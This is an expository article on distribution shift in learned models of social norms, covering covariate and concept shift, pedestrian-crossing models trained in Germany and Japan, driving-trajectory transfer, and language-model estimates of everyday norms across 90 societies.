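# Distribution shift in learned models of social norms

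## Norms, learned predictors and distribution shift

A social norm is a standard of acceptable behaviour that members of a group share and uphold through approval and disapproval. Norms govern, for example, how loudly people talk in a library and whether colleagues greet each other with a kiss, and most are unwritten. Since about 2020, researchers have trained computer models on large collections of human judgments to predict how people would judge or respond to an everyday act from a description of it. These models can be accurate about the people whose judgments they learned from, but their predictions often worsen when the country, the period or the kind of situation changes. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is applied to. It can harm predictions in several ways, which require different remedies.

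### What people do, approve of and expect

Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, finds that social norms are understood across all the social sciences as behaviour that a group collectively approves or disapproves of, and enforces by sanctions. A sanction is any reaction that penalises a breach, from a pointed silence to exclusion from the group. Legal norms also carry penalties, but a state lays them down explicitly, whereas social norms are often unspoken and nobody can date their origin. Social norms are harder to distinguish from moral norms. Bicchieri does so by conditionality. People follow a social norm on the condition that others follow it, so "nobody pays" is a passable excuse for not paying one's dues, but no one would accept such an excuse for killing prisoners.

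Because of that condition, a norm depends on beliefs about other people, and the word "norm" can refer to several different quantities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes what people actually do from personal normative beliefs, which are what each person thinks ought to be done. It separates both from expectations about other people. An empirical expectation concerns what others will do, and a normative expectation concerns what others think ought to be done. A common habit need not involve either expectation. Nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, for example, but not because others do.

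People's own views, their expectations of others' views, and their behaviour can differ widely. In one study that the encyclopedia describes, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet the landlords estimated that only half of other landlords would. A model trained on the landlords' own views would predict universal acceptance, while one trained on their expectations would predict an even split, and each would be right about what it had learned. *Perceived Social Norms and Information Disclosure* (2026) presents an economic model in which a person weighs material gain against departing from the norm they perceive. Behaviour in that model reflects both the perceived norm and the material loss from complying, so a predictor trained only on behaviour learns the two combined.

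The same distinction applies to sanctions. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) gave 871 raters from the online platform Prolific descriptions of norm breaches drawn from a set of 450, and asked both what observers would do and what they should do. Raters expected gossip but did not endorse it. Doing nothing made up 22% of the reactions they expected from family and close friends, 38% from co-workers and acquaintances, and 60% from strangers. Six language models, given the same questions, predicted sanctions where the raters expected none. A model may therefore correctly label an act as wrong and still mispredict how people will react to it.

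### What a norm model takes in and puts out

In the simplest case, the input is a short description of a situation and the output is a judgment of it. The input may also name a country, a year or a group. The output may be a category such as "rude", a number on a scale of appropriateness, a sentence, or a distribution over the possible answers to a survey question (say, 20% "never justifiable", 35% something in between, and so on). If x is the input and y is the human judgment, the model estimates P(y | x), the probability of each judgment given the input.

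*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) was an early large collection of situations paired with social norms. Its 104,000 one-sentence situations came from two Reddit forums, a corpus of short stories and the Dear Abby advice column. Crowd workers wrote 292,000 "rules of thumb" about them, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Workers then labelled each rule along twelve dimensions, including a five-point judgment of the act, from very bad (−2) to very good (+2), and the share of people who would probably agree. Language models trained on this material learned to write rules for situations they had not seen. When people rated the relevance of the rules from 1 to 3, the best model scored 2.78 and a rule picked at random scored 1.25.

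However, the new situations in that test came from the same four sources as the training data, and the rules came from the same pool of workers. Of the 137 workers, 89% identified as white and 94% had spent ten or more years in the United States. Forbes and colleagues acknowledged that they were studying the judgments of English-speaking cultures in North America, and they gave kissing on the cheek as an example of an act whose acceptability varies drastically elsewhere.

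In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) introduced Delphi, a model that takes in a situation and returns a short verdict. Its training set of 1.7 million judgments drew largely on Social Chemistry. Delphi labelled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. It matched crowd workers' judgments on 92.8% of unseen examples, against 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model, and its public demonstration drew over four million queries. A reply, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), accepted that such a model might give roughly the answers one would get by polling the population behind its data, but objected to expecting anything more of it. The 92.8% was measured on examples from the same collection, so it doesn't show how well Delphi would match the judgments of another population. A later journal version, *Investigating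 machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reported that Delphi correctly labelled a cheek kiss normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but also labelled eating with the left hand normal in India, where people consider it unclean.

In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) measured whose judgments these resources matched. They collected new judgments from 612 volunteers on 300 Social Chemistry examples, chosen partly for being controversial. For each demographic group, they averaged the answers to each example and correlated the averages with the original labels. The correlation was 0.76 for people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries, 0.54 for those from African and Islamic countries and 0.45 for Latin Americans. GPT-4's correlations with the same groups were 0.74, 0.47 and 0.47. Delphi's correlations were lower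 for most groups, and its highest was with people from the Baltic countries (0.72), compared with 0.61 for those from English-speaking countries.

Noise probably accounts for part of these gaps. The English-speaking group supplied 8,289 judgments, or about 28 per example, while the Latin American group supplied 281, or about one per example. One person's answer is a poor estimate of a group's average, which lowers the correlation. But the Baltic group's 140 judgments correlated at 0.73 with the Social Chemistry labels, so a small sample does not necessarily produce a low correlation. The study is good evidence that the match varied between populations, but weaker evidence of the exact size of any one gap.

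### Covariate shift and concept shift

When a model moves to a new setting, situations can come up more or less often, and people can judge them differently. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) proposed definitions that separate these two changes, after different researchers had used the same name for different changes.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the frequency of the inputs, while P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a model learns from office workers' questions, mostly about phone calls and shared kitchens, and then answers questions at a beach resort, mostly about swimwear and loud music. If the office workers and the resort guests would judge each of these acts alike, only the mix of questions has changed. Concept shift is a change in P(y | x) while the inputs stay the same. For example, eating with the left hand is described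 the same way in Ohio and India but judged differently. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives a milder example from one country, the different names Americans use for soft drinks in different regions.

Crossing a border usually changes both the situations a model encounters (covariate shift) and how people judge them (concept shift). Moreno-Torres and colleagues set this combination aside because they considered it impossible to solve. Their view is understandable when a model has no data from the new place. Under covariate shift alone, the old judgments remain valid, so the model can give more weight to training examples that resemble the new situations. Under concept shift, some of those examples may be wrong about the new place, and the training data doesn't show which ones.

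The kind of shift a model faces also depends on what its input contains. If the input is only "eating with the left hand", a move to India is a concept shift, because the judgment of that input changes. If the input is "eating with the left hand, in India", the judgment stays the same and only the frequency of India in the input changes. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) similarly attributes the prevalence of concept shift in tabular data to missing variables and hidden confounders. Naming the country helps only if the model has some evidence about that country.

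Researchers need a distance between distributions to measure the size of a shift. A common choice is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that answers must move along a response scale to turn one distribution into another. Suppose that on a scale from 1 to 5, everyone in one town answers 3, while in another town half answer 1 and half answer 5. Both averages are 3, but every answer has to move two points to turn one set into the other, so the distance is 2. On an ordered scale with steps of one, researchers can compute the distance by finding the share of people in each town who answered at or below each point, taking the absolute difference between the two shares, and adding up the differences. Here the difference is 0.5 at each point from 1 to 4 and zero at 5, which adds up to 2.

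*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) applies optimal transport to the inputs as well. It pairs situations in the old data with situations in the new data at the lowest total transport cost, and uses that cost to measure covariate shift. It then measures concept shift by comparing the distributions of judgments within each pair. The pairing allows a comparison even when a situation occurs in only one of the two settings, where the plain definitions have no second set of judgments to compare with the first.

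### The World Values Survey and its map

Measuring concept shift between societies requires asking people in many countries the same questions repeatedly over time. The best-known source is the World Values Survey (WVS), which has run in waves since 1981. Researchers often reduce its answers to a position on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects the importance people place on religion, obedience to authority and traditional family norms. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise tolerance, gender equality, participation and quality of life.

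Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, compute a country's position on the map from ten survey indicators. Eight are rating questions, such as how justifiable some conduct is from 1 to 10, or how proud respondents are of their nationality from 1 to 4. Another asks respondents to choose up to five qualities that children should learn at home, and four of the choices count: independence, determination, religious faith and obedience. The last asks for the two most important national goals out of four. For each of the resulting thirteen components, the researchers subtract the average over all respondents, divide by the standard deviation, and flip the sign where necessary so that higher always means more secular-rational or more self-expressive. A country's coordinate on each axis is the unweighted average of that axis's components. On this scale the average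 country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

The same arithmetic works for a model's answers, so the map is convenient for testing. However, it measures norms only coarsely. Respondents mostly report what they themselves value or find justifiable. A survey of this type would have shown that the landlords were unanimously tolerant, but missed their belief that half of their colleagues were not. Broad values are also a poor guide to how people judge particular acts. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) points out that the pattern of differences between societies can change from one everyday behaviour to the next, so two countries could share a point on the map and disagree about eating on the bus.

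### Why estimates grow uncertain away from the data

A model is less reliable about situations and societies unlike those it learned from, even where nobody's judgment has changed. A straight line, the simplest learned predictor, shows why. Suppose the average rating of some act rises or falls steadily with a feature x of a society, such as its position on one axis of the map. A researcher has n observations whose x values average x̄, and each observed rating includes random noise with standard deviation s. The researcher fits the line by least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors.

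The fitted line passes through the average of the data, at height ȳ above x̄, and its prediction at any x is ȳ + b(x − x̄), where b is the estimated slope. Both ȳ and b would come out a little differently with another sample. The variance of ȳ is s²/n. The variance of b is s²/Sxx, where Sxx is the sum of the squared distances (xᵢ − x̄)², so that data spread widely along x pin the slope down better. The two errors are uncorrelated, and their variances add:

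variance of the prediction at x = s²(1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx)

This is the estimation variance, which measures how much a prediction would change if the model had learned from a different sample. With s = 1, n = 100 and Sxx = 100, it is 0.01 at the centre and 0.01 + 25/100 = 0.26 five units away. The typical error grows from 0.1 to about 0.51 rating points. Five units is five standard deviations of x in this example, but a society can easily be that unusual on some feature that matters.

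Ten extra observations at the distant point would cut the variance there from 0.26 to about 0.07. Getting the same reduction from the original range would take 260 more observations, spread out like the first hundred. This is a statistical reason to collect a few answers from a new place before relying on a model there.

The formula assumes that the true relation is a straight line and continues unchanged out to the distant point. It covers only the error from having a finite sample. A prediction can also be wrong on average over all possible samples, which statisticians call bias. The expected squared error in predicting a society's average rating is the squared bias plus the estimation variance. Language models are far more complicated than a line, and no such simple formula gives their uncertainty about a new country, but the distinction between the two sources of error still applies.

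### Pooling two sets of norms

Bias can be large even when estimation variance is close to zero. Suppose a training set contains judgments of one act from two groups, on the scale from −2 to +2. Group A supplies 80% of the judgments and always rates the act +2, while group B supplies the rest and always rates it −1. The descriptions do not record who is answering, so the model has to give a single prediction for both groups. The prediction that minimises the average squared error is the overall average, 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.4, which matches neither group's rating.

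| | Group A | Group B | Average, 80% A | Average, 20% A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rating | +2 | −1 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Prediction | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Squared error | 0.36 | 5.76 | 1.44 | 4.68 |

The error is sixteen times as large for the minority. Its average over the training population, 1.44, has a direct interpretation through the law of total variance, which splits the variance of a quantity Y across groups G into two parts:

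Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | G)] + Var(E[Y | G])

The first term is the average disagreement inside the groups, which is zero here because each group is unanimous. The second is the variance of the group averages around the overall average, 0.8 × 0.6² + 0.2 × 2.4² = 1.44. All of the model's error therefore comes from the difference between the groups, which the model cannot detect. Collecting more answers would not reduce this error. With 10,000 answers, the standard error of the estimate 1.4 would be 0.012, but the prediction for group B would still be 2.4 points too high.

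If the model is then used in a town with the proportions reversed, the average judgment of the act is −0.4 instead of 1.4, and the mean squared error rises from 1.44 to 4.68, even though nobody has changed their mind. The move is a concept shift for this model, but it would be a harmless covariate shift for a model that had each person's group as an input, since that model would predict +2 and −1 correctly in either town.

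The model's predictions did not change with the move. They showed no difference between the groups before or after it, but the error more than tripled. An analyst who checked only whether the predictions were stable would have found nothing wrong. Estimation variance measures how much predictions would differ across possible training samples. It is separate from how much a single trained model's predictions vary between societies, and either can be small while the error is large.

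### How much should predictions vary?

The spread ratio is the standard deviation of a model's predictions divided by the standard deviation of the human answers. Researchers can compute it between societies, using each society's average, or within one society, using individual answers. A ratio of 1 means the predictions vary as much as the human answers. In the pooled example, the ratio between the groups is 0, which is a failure. But when a model predicts averages, a ratio below 1 is not always a failure, because predictions based on limited information should vary less than the actual averages.

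In a variant of the example, the groups are equal in size and the model's input includes a clue, perhaps the dialect of the question, that identifies the group correctly 80% of the time. When the clue points to A, the best prediction is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.4. When it points to B, the best prediction is −0.4. The two predictions are 1.8 points apart, whereas the true ratings are 3 points apart, so the spread ratio is 0.6. The correlation between predictions and true ratings is also 0.6.

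The agreement is no coincidence. Write σₚ for the standard deviation of the predictions, σₜ for that of the true values and r for the correlation between them. If the two averages are equal, the mean squared error is

σₚ² + σₜ² − 2rσₚσₜ

Stretching or shrinking the predictions around their average changes σₚ but not r. The expression is smallest when σₚ/σₜ = r. So if a least-squares predictor is well calibrated, meaning that the true values average v wherever it predicts v, its spread ratio equals its correlation with the truth. The same result follows from the errors. A least-squares fit leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the predictions, since any remaining correlation would allow a better fit. The covariance of predictions and truth therefore equals σₚ², and dividing by σₚσₜ gives r = σₚ/σₜ.

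Forcing predictions to vary as much as people do can increase their error. In the example with the clue, a model that predicted +2 or −1 would match the human spread exactly, but its mean squared error would rise from 1.44 to 1.8. The increase is larger when the information is weaker. If σₜ is 1 and r is 0.3, the calibrated predictor, with a spread ratio of 0.3, has an error of 0.91. A model that gives every society the same correct average has an error of 1. A model with the full human spread has an error of 1.4, so discarding its information about the differences between societies would make it more accurate.

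A spread ratio is hard to interpret without the correlation. For everyday norms, the relevant one is the cross-cultural correlation, which measures how well a model's estimates for a scenario track differences in acceptance across societies. Eriksson and colleagues found average spread ratios of 0.43 to 0.49 for four language models across 90 societies, but average cross-cultural correlations of only 0.23 to 0.33. This suggests that the estimates vary less across societies than real acceptance does, but still more than the information in them justifies.

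The rule assumes that the average level is correct. In the reversed town, the pooled model was 1.8 points too high on average, and adjusting the spread would not remove that error. The rule also depends on calibration that was checked on a particular population, so a concept shift can break it without warning.

The rule also doesn't justify a narrow spread when the task is to reproduce the range of individual answers within one society. The target is then the whole distribution, so the right spread ratio is 1, however little the model knows about any single person. Rai and colleagues found that ratings of emotional intensity varied less in all six of their models than among human raters. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, can narrow the range of answers further. If a model answered 3 for every resident of the town split between 1 and 5, its average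 would be exactly right, but its answers would be at a Wasserstein distance of 2 from the residents' own.

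## Moving a pedestrian model between Germany and Japan

Crossing a road is a useful first case because researchers ran the same experiment in two countries, so both the training data and the test data are fully known. The size of the gap in traffic that people wait for depends on how fast they walk, and perhaps also on how much caution their society expects. But gap size measures behaviour, so researchers can't tell from it whether people are following a shared standard or are each cautious for their own reasons.

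### One street in two cities

Sprenger, Hell and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Cultural Behavior Analysis of Street-Crossing Pedestrians in Japan and Germany*, studied how people in Saarbrücken and Tokyo crossed a virtual street. They mirrored the street for Japan, where traffic keeps left. In each city, 60 people wearing virtual-reality headsets each physically walked across the street 60 times. Cars came from both directions at 30 km/h, with gaps of 2.5 to 8.5 seconds between them. In 15 trials, participants crossed alone. In another 15, there was a zebra crossing about six metres away, which they could use or ignore. In the remaining 30, virtual pedestrians crossed beside them, taking either a safe gap of 6.5 seconds or a risky one of 4 seconds. Cars stopped only for people near the zebra crossing.

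When crossing alone, Japanese participants accepted gaps of 6.11 seconds on average and German participants 5.94. The difference is statistically significant but less than half the standard deviation among participants in either country. Other differences were larger. The median wait was 14.1 seconds in Japan and 10.2 in Germany, and 23 Japanese participants failed to finish a crossing within the 60-second limit, compared with one German participant.

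Sixteen Japanese participants always used the zebra crossing but twelve never did, so they were not simply more cautious than the Germans, of whom seven always used it and seven never did. Germans tended to cut the corner in an arc, while Japanese participants either used the crossing fully or walked straight across the road, even when waiting for a gap in traffic took longer than the detour to the crossing.

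The groups differed in more than nationality. The Germans came from the local university and were 25 years old on average, while the Japanese participants, whom a recruiting company found in the general population, were 36. A later analysis matched the age ranges and found similar results, which makes age a less likely explanation. But students may still differ from other people, and one city can't represent a whole country. A collision in the simulator also only ended the trial, so people may have taken risks there that they would avoid on a real street.

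### Errors at home and abroad

In *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan*, Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues (2024) trained models on these data, using 3,547 trials from Germany and 3,398 from Japan. The models predicted the length of the gap a person would accept where there was no zebra crossing, whether a person would use a zebra crossing, and the path the person would take in trials that had one.

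The inputs were 14 numbers available before the person stepped into the road. Two were the waiting time and the average walking speed. The other twelve described the gaps the person had let pass. They gave the number of gaps and the length of the largest for the near lane, the far lane and both together, each measured once between the cars and once taking account of the pedestrian's own movement. For the paths, Zhang and colleagues also tried adding five numbers from the moment of stepping out, which were the distance and speed of the car in each lane and the distance to the zebra crossing. The country was not an input, so any difference in how Germans and Japanese act on the same numbers would be a concept shift for these models.

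There were four types of model. The simplest was a linear model, with a logistic version for the yes-or-no question about the zebra crossing. A support vector machine, which separates two classes with the best boundary it can find, was used only for that question. A random forest averaged 100 shallow decision trees, and a small neural network had two hidden layers. The table gives their errors, and lower numbers are better throughout.

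| Task and model | Tested in Germany, trained in Germany | Tested in Germany, trained in Japan | Tested in Japan, trained in Japan | Tested in Japan, trained in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted gap, mean error (s)** | | | | |
| Linear | 1.095 | 1.099 | 1.030 | 1.080 |
| Random forest | 1.091 | 1.118 | 1.071 | 1.121 |
| Neural network | 1.075 | 1.086 | 1.044 | 1.054 |
| **Zebra use, wrong predictions (%)** | | | | |
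| Logistic | 9.8 | 15.4 | 9.3 | 13.5 |
| Support vector machine | 8.3 | 12.8 | 7.5 | 12.7 |
| Random forest | 8.2 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 17.3 |
| Neural network | 5.7 | 8.8 | 5.7 | 9.1 |
| **Path, before stepping out (m)** | | | | |
| Linear | 0.935 | 1.386 | 1.240 | 1.510 |
| Random forest | 0.682 | 0.801 | 0.778 | 1.007 |
| Neural network | 0.688 | 0.711 | 0.673 | 0.950 |
| **Path, with the five added inputs (m)** | | | | |
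| Linear | 0.452 | 0.469 | 0.455 | 0.585 |
| Random forest | 0.414 | 0.440 | 0.423 | 0.460 |
| Neural network | 0.441 | 0.454 | 0.445 | 0.549 |

The gap predictions transferred well, with errors at most 5% higher than those of a local model. The German-trained network had a lower error in Japan (1.054 seconds) than in Germany (1.075 seconds) because the Japanese choices were easier to predict. A network trained in Japan did slightly better there.

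Predictions of zebra crossing use transferred badly. The network's error rate rose by more than half in both directions, and the random forest trained on German data made twice as many mistakes in Japan as the one trained on Japanese data.

For paths predicted before people stepped out, the German-trained network's error in Japan was 41% higher than the local network's, while the Japanese-trained network's error in Germany was only 3% higher than the local network's there. Almost all of the German-trained network's extra error came from people who walked straight across. Its error for them was 1.378 metres, against 0.683 for the local network. For people who used the zebra crossing, the errors were 0.634 and 0.626. The network probably predicted that people walking straight across would head towards the zebra crossing, since even Germans who didn't use it tended to drift that way. Once the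 inputs included people's distance from the crossing when they stepped out, the German-trained forest's error for those walking straight across was 0.367 metres, close to the local forest's 0.337.

The table slightly favours the local models. Zhang and colleagues split the data by trial, so a local model's training data usually included other crossings by the same person. When they kept each person's trials together, the German-trained network's error for German gaps rose to 1.132 seconds, above the Japanese-trained network's 1.097. For gap choice, training on the same person's crossings may therefore have mattered more than training on data from the same country. The Japanese-trained network was still worse at predicting zebra crossing use in Germany, with an error rate of 8.7% against 6.3% for the local network.

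Performance can drop much more with recordings of real streets. *GLANCE-LT* (2026) tested models on JAAD, a set of traffic videos in which a larger share of pedestrians crossed than in PIE, the set the models were trained on. One model did worse than chance at telling crossers from non-crossers. Its accuracy when predicting four seconds ahead was still 70%, because it predicted that almost nobody would cross and 66% of the examples showed people who didn't.

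### The same situation, a different decision

Both covariate shift and concept shift occurred between Saarbrücken and Tokyo. The covariate shift was in how long people had waited and how many gaps they had let pass by the time they crossed. In the trials without a zebra crossing, the median wait was 12.7 seconds in Japan and 9.5 in Germany, and people had most often let four gaps pass in Japan and three in Germany. The concept shift was in the size of the gap people accepted in the same situation. After letting more than five gaps pass, Japanese participants accepted gaps averaging 5.8 to 6.2 seconds and Germans 5.4 to 5.8. Among people who had waited equally long, accepted gaps differed by about 0.2 seconds between the two countries.

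Zhang and colleagues don't divide the loss between the two shifts, but a rough calculation shows that the concept shift alone could account for all of it on the gap task. Suppose a model's errors at home follow a bell curve centred on zero, with an average size of 1.05 seconds, which gives a standard deviation σ of about 1.3. If the model moves to a country where everyone accepts a gap d seconds longer, the average size of its errors grows by a factor of about 1 + d²/(2σ²). For d = 0.2 the increase is 0.01 seconds, and for d = 0.4 it is 0.05. The German-trained models' actual losses in Japan were between 0.01 and 0.05 seconds.

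The same calculation explains why the gap models seemed to transfer well. People within each country differed so much that a consistent difference between the countries barely changed the average error. A small rise in error is therefore weak evidence that two societies share a norm. The models' predictions also varied much less than the gaps people accepted, so they contained little local detail that could be lost in the transfer. The middle half of the gaps accepted in Germany spanned 3.0 seconds, while the middle half of the predictions spanned 1.5 seconds for the network and 0.7 seconds for the forest.

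In the zebra trials, the median wait was 10.3 seconds in Japan and 7.3 in Germany. The German network predicted zebra use less accurately after longer waits even in Germany, where its accuracy fell from 97.4% after 5 seconds to 88.0% after 15. The longer waits did not make the task itself harder, because the Japanese-trained network was just as accurate in Japan as the German one was in Germany. Either the German data contained too few long waits for the network to learn from reliably, which is a problem of estimation variance, or a long wait meant something different in Japan. The Japanese participants' willingness to wait and then walk straight across suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

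Germans and Japanese may also react differently to other pedestrians, which would be another concept shift, but the evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that when a virtual companion took the risky 4-second gap, the median gap Germans accepted fell from 6.5 to 5.5 seconds, while the Japanese median stayed at 6.5. Sprenger and colleagues, analysing the same experiment, found no significant effect of risky companions and no difference between the countries in how people followed others.

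### Grouping trials by similarity

Zhang and colleagues then tried to build a single model for both countries by clustering, which groups similar examples without being told what the groups should be. Their method, agglomerative clustering, begins with every example as its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. For accepted gaps and zebra use, they clustered the inputs and gave the model this information during training. The procedure for paths had more steps:

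1. Cluster the paths in the training data into two or three groups.
2. Train a classifier to predict a person's group from the inputs available before the crossing.
3. Train a path model that uses the group as well as those inputs.
4. For a new person, predict the group first and then the path.

They compared this with a separate model for each country, one model trained on the merged data, and one trained on the merged data with the country as an extra input. The table shows errors on people who were not in the training data, averaged over the two countries. For paths, it shows the better result of the network and the forest.

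| Training method | Accepted gap (s) | Zebra use, wrong (%) | Path before stepping out (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 1.082 | 5.9 | 0.787 |
| Merged data | 1.064 | 4.8 | 0.727 |
| Merged data with country | 1.076 | 5.9 | 0.720 |
| Merged data with clusters | 1.055 | 5.2 | 0.645 |

Merging the data gave better predictions than separate models on all three tasks. With only 60 people per country, the benefit of a larger sample outweighed the harm of mixing two sets of habits. Clustering improved the gap predictions by a further 0.009 seconds, which is negligible, and made the predictions of zebra use worse than merging alone. It substantially improved only the path predictions, by 11%.

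Even that gain depended little on anything specific to Germany or Japan. With two clusters, the grouping matched zebra crossing use in 97.4% of German trials and 99.4% of Japanese trials. Training the classifier directly on zebra crossing use worked slightly better than clustering, with an error of 0.632 metres. The method also requires data from both countries, so it can't be applied to a third country without data from there.

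### Road layout or driving customs

Models that predict vehicle paths offer a larger test, with hundreds of thousands of recorded trajectories. But the roads change along with the drivers, a complication that the virtual street avoided. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, list unfamiliar road geometry and shifting driving norms as separate difficulties for self-driving cars.

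An early benchmark, Argoverse-shift, isolated the effect of road shape. Ye, Zhou and Wang (2023) introduced it in *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization*. They sorted American driving data into ten groups by features such as lane angle, trained models on seven groups and tested them on the other three. The average error of HiVT, one of the stronger models, was 12.5% higher on the unfamiliar groups. They then described each car's position by its distance along the lane and its offset from the lane's centre, so that a bend was represented like a straight road. The increase in error fell to 1.6%. Most of it had therefore come from road shape, which is expected because the benchmark grouped the data that way.

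Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024), in *UniTraj*, converted several large driving datasets to one format and found that models performed much worse whenever they were moved from one dataset to another. Within one dataset, they also trained a separate model for each of three cities, using 10,000 examples per city. The error score was roughly the distance in metres between a car's final position and the nearest of six predictions, plus a penalty for giving that prediction a low probability. In Pittsburgh, the local model scored 2.4 and the Boston model 4.1. In Singapore, where traffic keeps left, the local model scored 2.1 and the Boston model 3.4. The Boston model therefore trailed the local model by more in another American city than in Singapore. Feng and colleagues attribute the Singapore model's poor average performance elsewhere to left-hand traffic, which is plausible, but left-hand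 traffic can't explain the Boston model's higher error in Pittsburgh.

*Beyond Features* (Demmler, Häringer and colleagues, 2025), from the engineering company Bosch, compares countries more directly, using traffic recorded in Stuttgart and in Sunnyvale, California, with the same map format for both. On a score like UniTraj's, where lower is better, the Stuttgart model reached 1.30 in Sunnyvale, slightly better than the local model's 1.35. The Sunnyvale model scored 2.42 in Stuttgart, where the local model scored 1.34. Since only one model did worse than the local one abroad, the results suggest that different driving customs were not the main obstacle. Demmler and colleagues point to the size and variety of the data, since the Stuttgart recordings were more numerous and better balanced between town and country. Training on both cities lowered the Sunnyvale score to 1.17, so local data still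 helped, but that gain combines the effects of customs, street layout and more examples.

Other recent tests also fail to separate customs from other differences between datasets. Park, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *COTTA*, applied a model trained on American traffic to data from the South Korean cities of Daejeon and Sejong. Its average error was 0.767 metres without retraining and 0.182 after they retrained only the decoder, the part that turns a representation of the scene into predicted paths. A model trained on the Korean data alone had an error of 0.540. The improvement from retraining the decoder could mean that Korean drivers behave differently in similar scenes, and Park and colleagues mention aggressive lane changes and frequent cutting-in. But the two datasets also differed in recording length, so the decoder may partly have been adjusting to the format. Westny, Axelsson and colleagues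 (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, showed across 552 pairs of datasets that a learned measure of similarity, which also combines behaviour with road layout, predicts how well a model will transfer.

In a simulator, researchers can change the roads and the drivers separately. Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, trained a virtual pedestrian by trial and error to cross roads where drivers didn't deliberately yield. On an unfamiliar map with similar traffic, its success rate barely changed, from 82.3% to 82.1%, though collisions rose from 7.5% to 9.5%. The researchers then made the traffic slower, sparser and much more willing to yield. The pedestrian had few collisions there even before retraining, but after further training it hesitated less and ran or stepped back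 less often. Collision counts alone would not have shown most of that adjustment. Because traffic speed and density changed along with yielding, the experiment doesn't show that yielding alone caused the new behaviour.

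## Estimating everyday norms in 90 societies

Unlike the pedestrian models, large language models train on text from much of the world, and users can name a society when they ask about an act. Naming it helps only if the model has learned how people there judge the act. Researchers have tested this by first checking how well models predict average judgments in the United States, then whether they predict how judgments differ in other societies.

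### Accuracy in the United States

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), giving about 40 ratings per scenario. The researchers then asked each language model five times to estimate the average American rating for each scenario, and averaged its answers. GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variance in the average ratings, and GPT-5's explained 91%.

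The study also compared the models with individual participants by measuring how far each one's ratings were from the averages. Participants could answer only in whole numbers, so the comparison is fairest when the models' estimates are rounded too. After rounding, GPT-4.5 was closer to the averages than 99.6% of participants, Gemini 2.5 Pro than 98.7%, GPT-5 than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0%. A journal version of the study followed in 2026.

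The comparison still favours the models, because they estimated the average while participants rated the acts themselves. If half the participants rate an act 3 and the other half rate it 7, every one of them is two points from the average, and a model that answers 5 is exactly right. Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared standard, not a personal preference. Even so, the participants might have done better if asked to guess the average. The study is strong evidence that models can predict average American judgments, but weaker evidence that they do it better than Americans could.

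The models also tended to make the same mistakes, with correlations between their errors ranging from 0.29 to 0.60. All four rated mumbling at the movies between 1 and 2, while the participants' average was 4. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models applied the word's negative connotations to a place where mumbling is the considerate way to talk. Three of the four also rated reading in church as much less appropriate than Americans did, perhaps because the participants were thinking of hymns and prayers. Agreement among several models is therefore weak evidence that they are right about a norm.

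### The same 150 scenarios in every society

The benchmark for other societies comes from *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Respondents used translated questionnaires to rate 150 scenarios, which combined 15 everyday behaviours, such as eating, arguing and kissing, with 10 situations. The six-point rating scale ran from −2.5 to +2.5. The median number of ratings for one scenario in one society was 54.

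Eriksson and colleagues compared the survey averages with estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each society and scenario, they asked each model five times what average rating people from that society would give, and averaged the answers. After exploring the results for GPT-5, and before testing the other three models, they publicly registered two predictions. They predicted that the estimates would differ too little between societies, and that they would track the differences better for behaviour that people consider vulgar. Both predictions held for all three models.

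| Model | Correlation within a society | Cross-cultural correlation | Spread ratio between societies | Spread ratio across scenarios | Average offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 1.58 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 1.42 | −0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 1.33 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 1.51 | −0.44 |

The correlation within a society compares a model's 150 estimates for, say, Ghana with Ghana's 150 average ratings. It is high if the model separates acts that Ghanaians accept from acts they don't. The cross-cultural correlation compares societies on a single scenario, such as arguing at a party.

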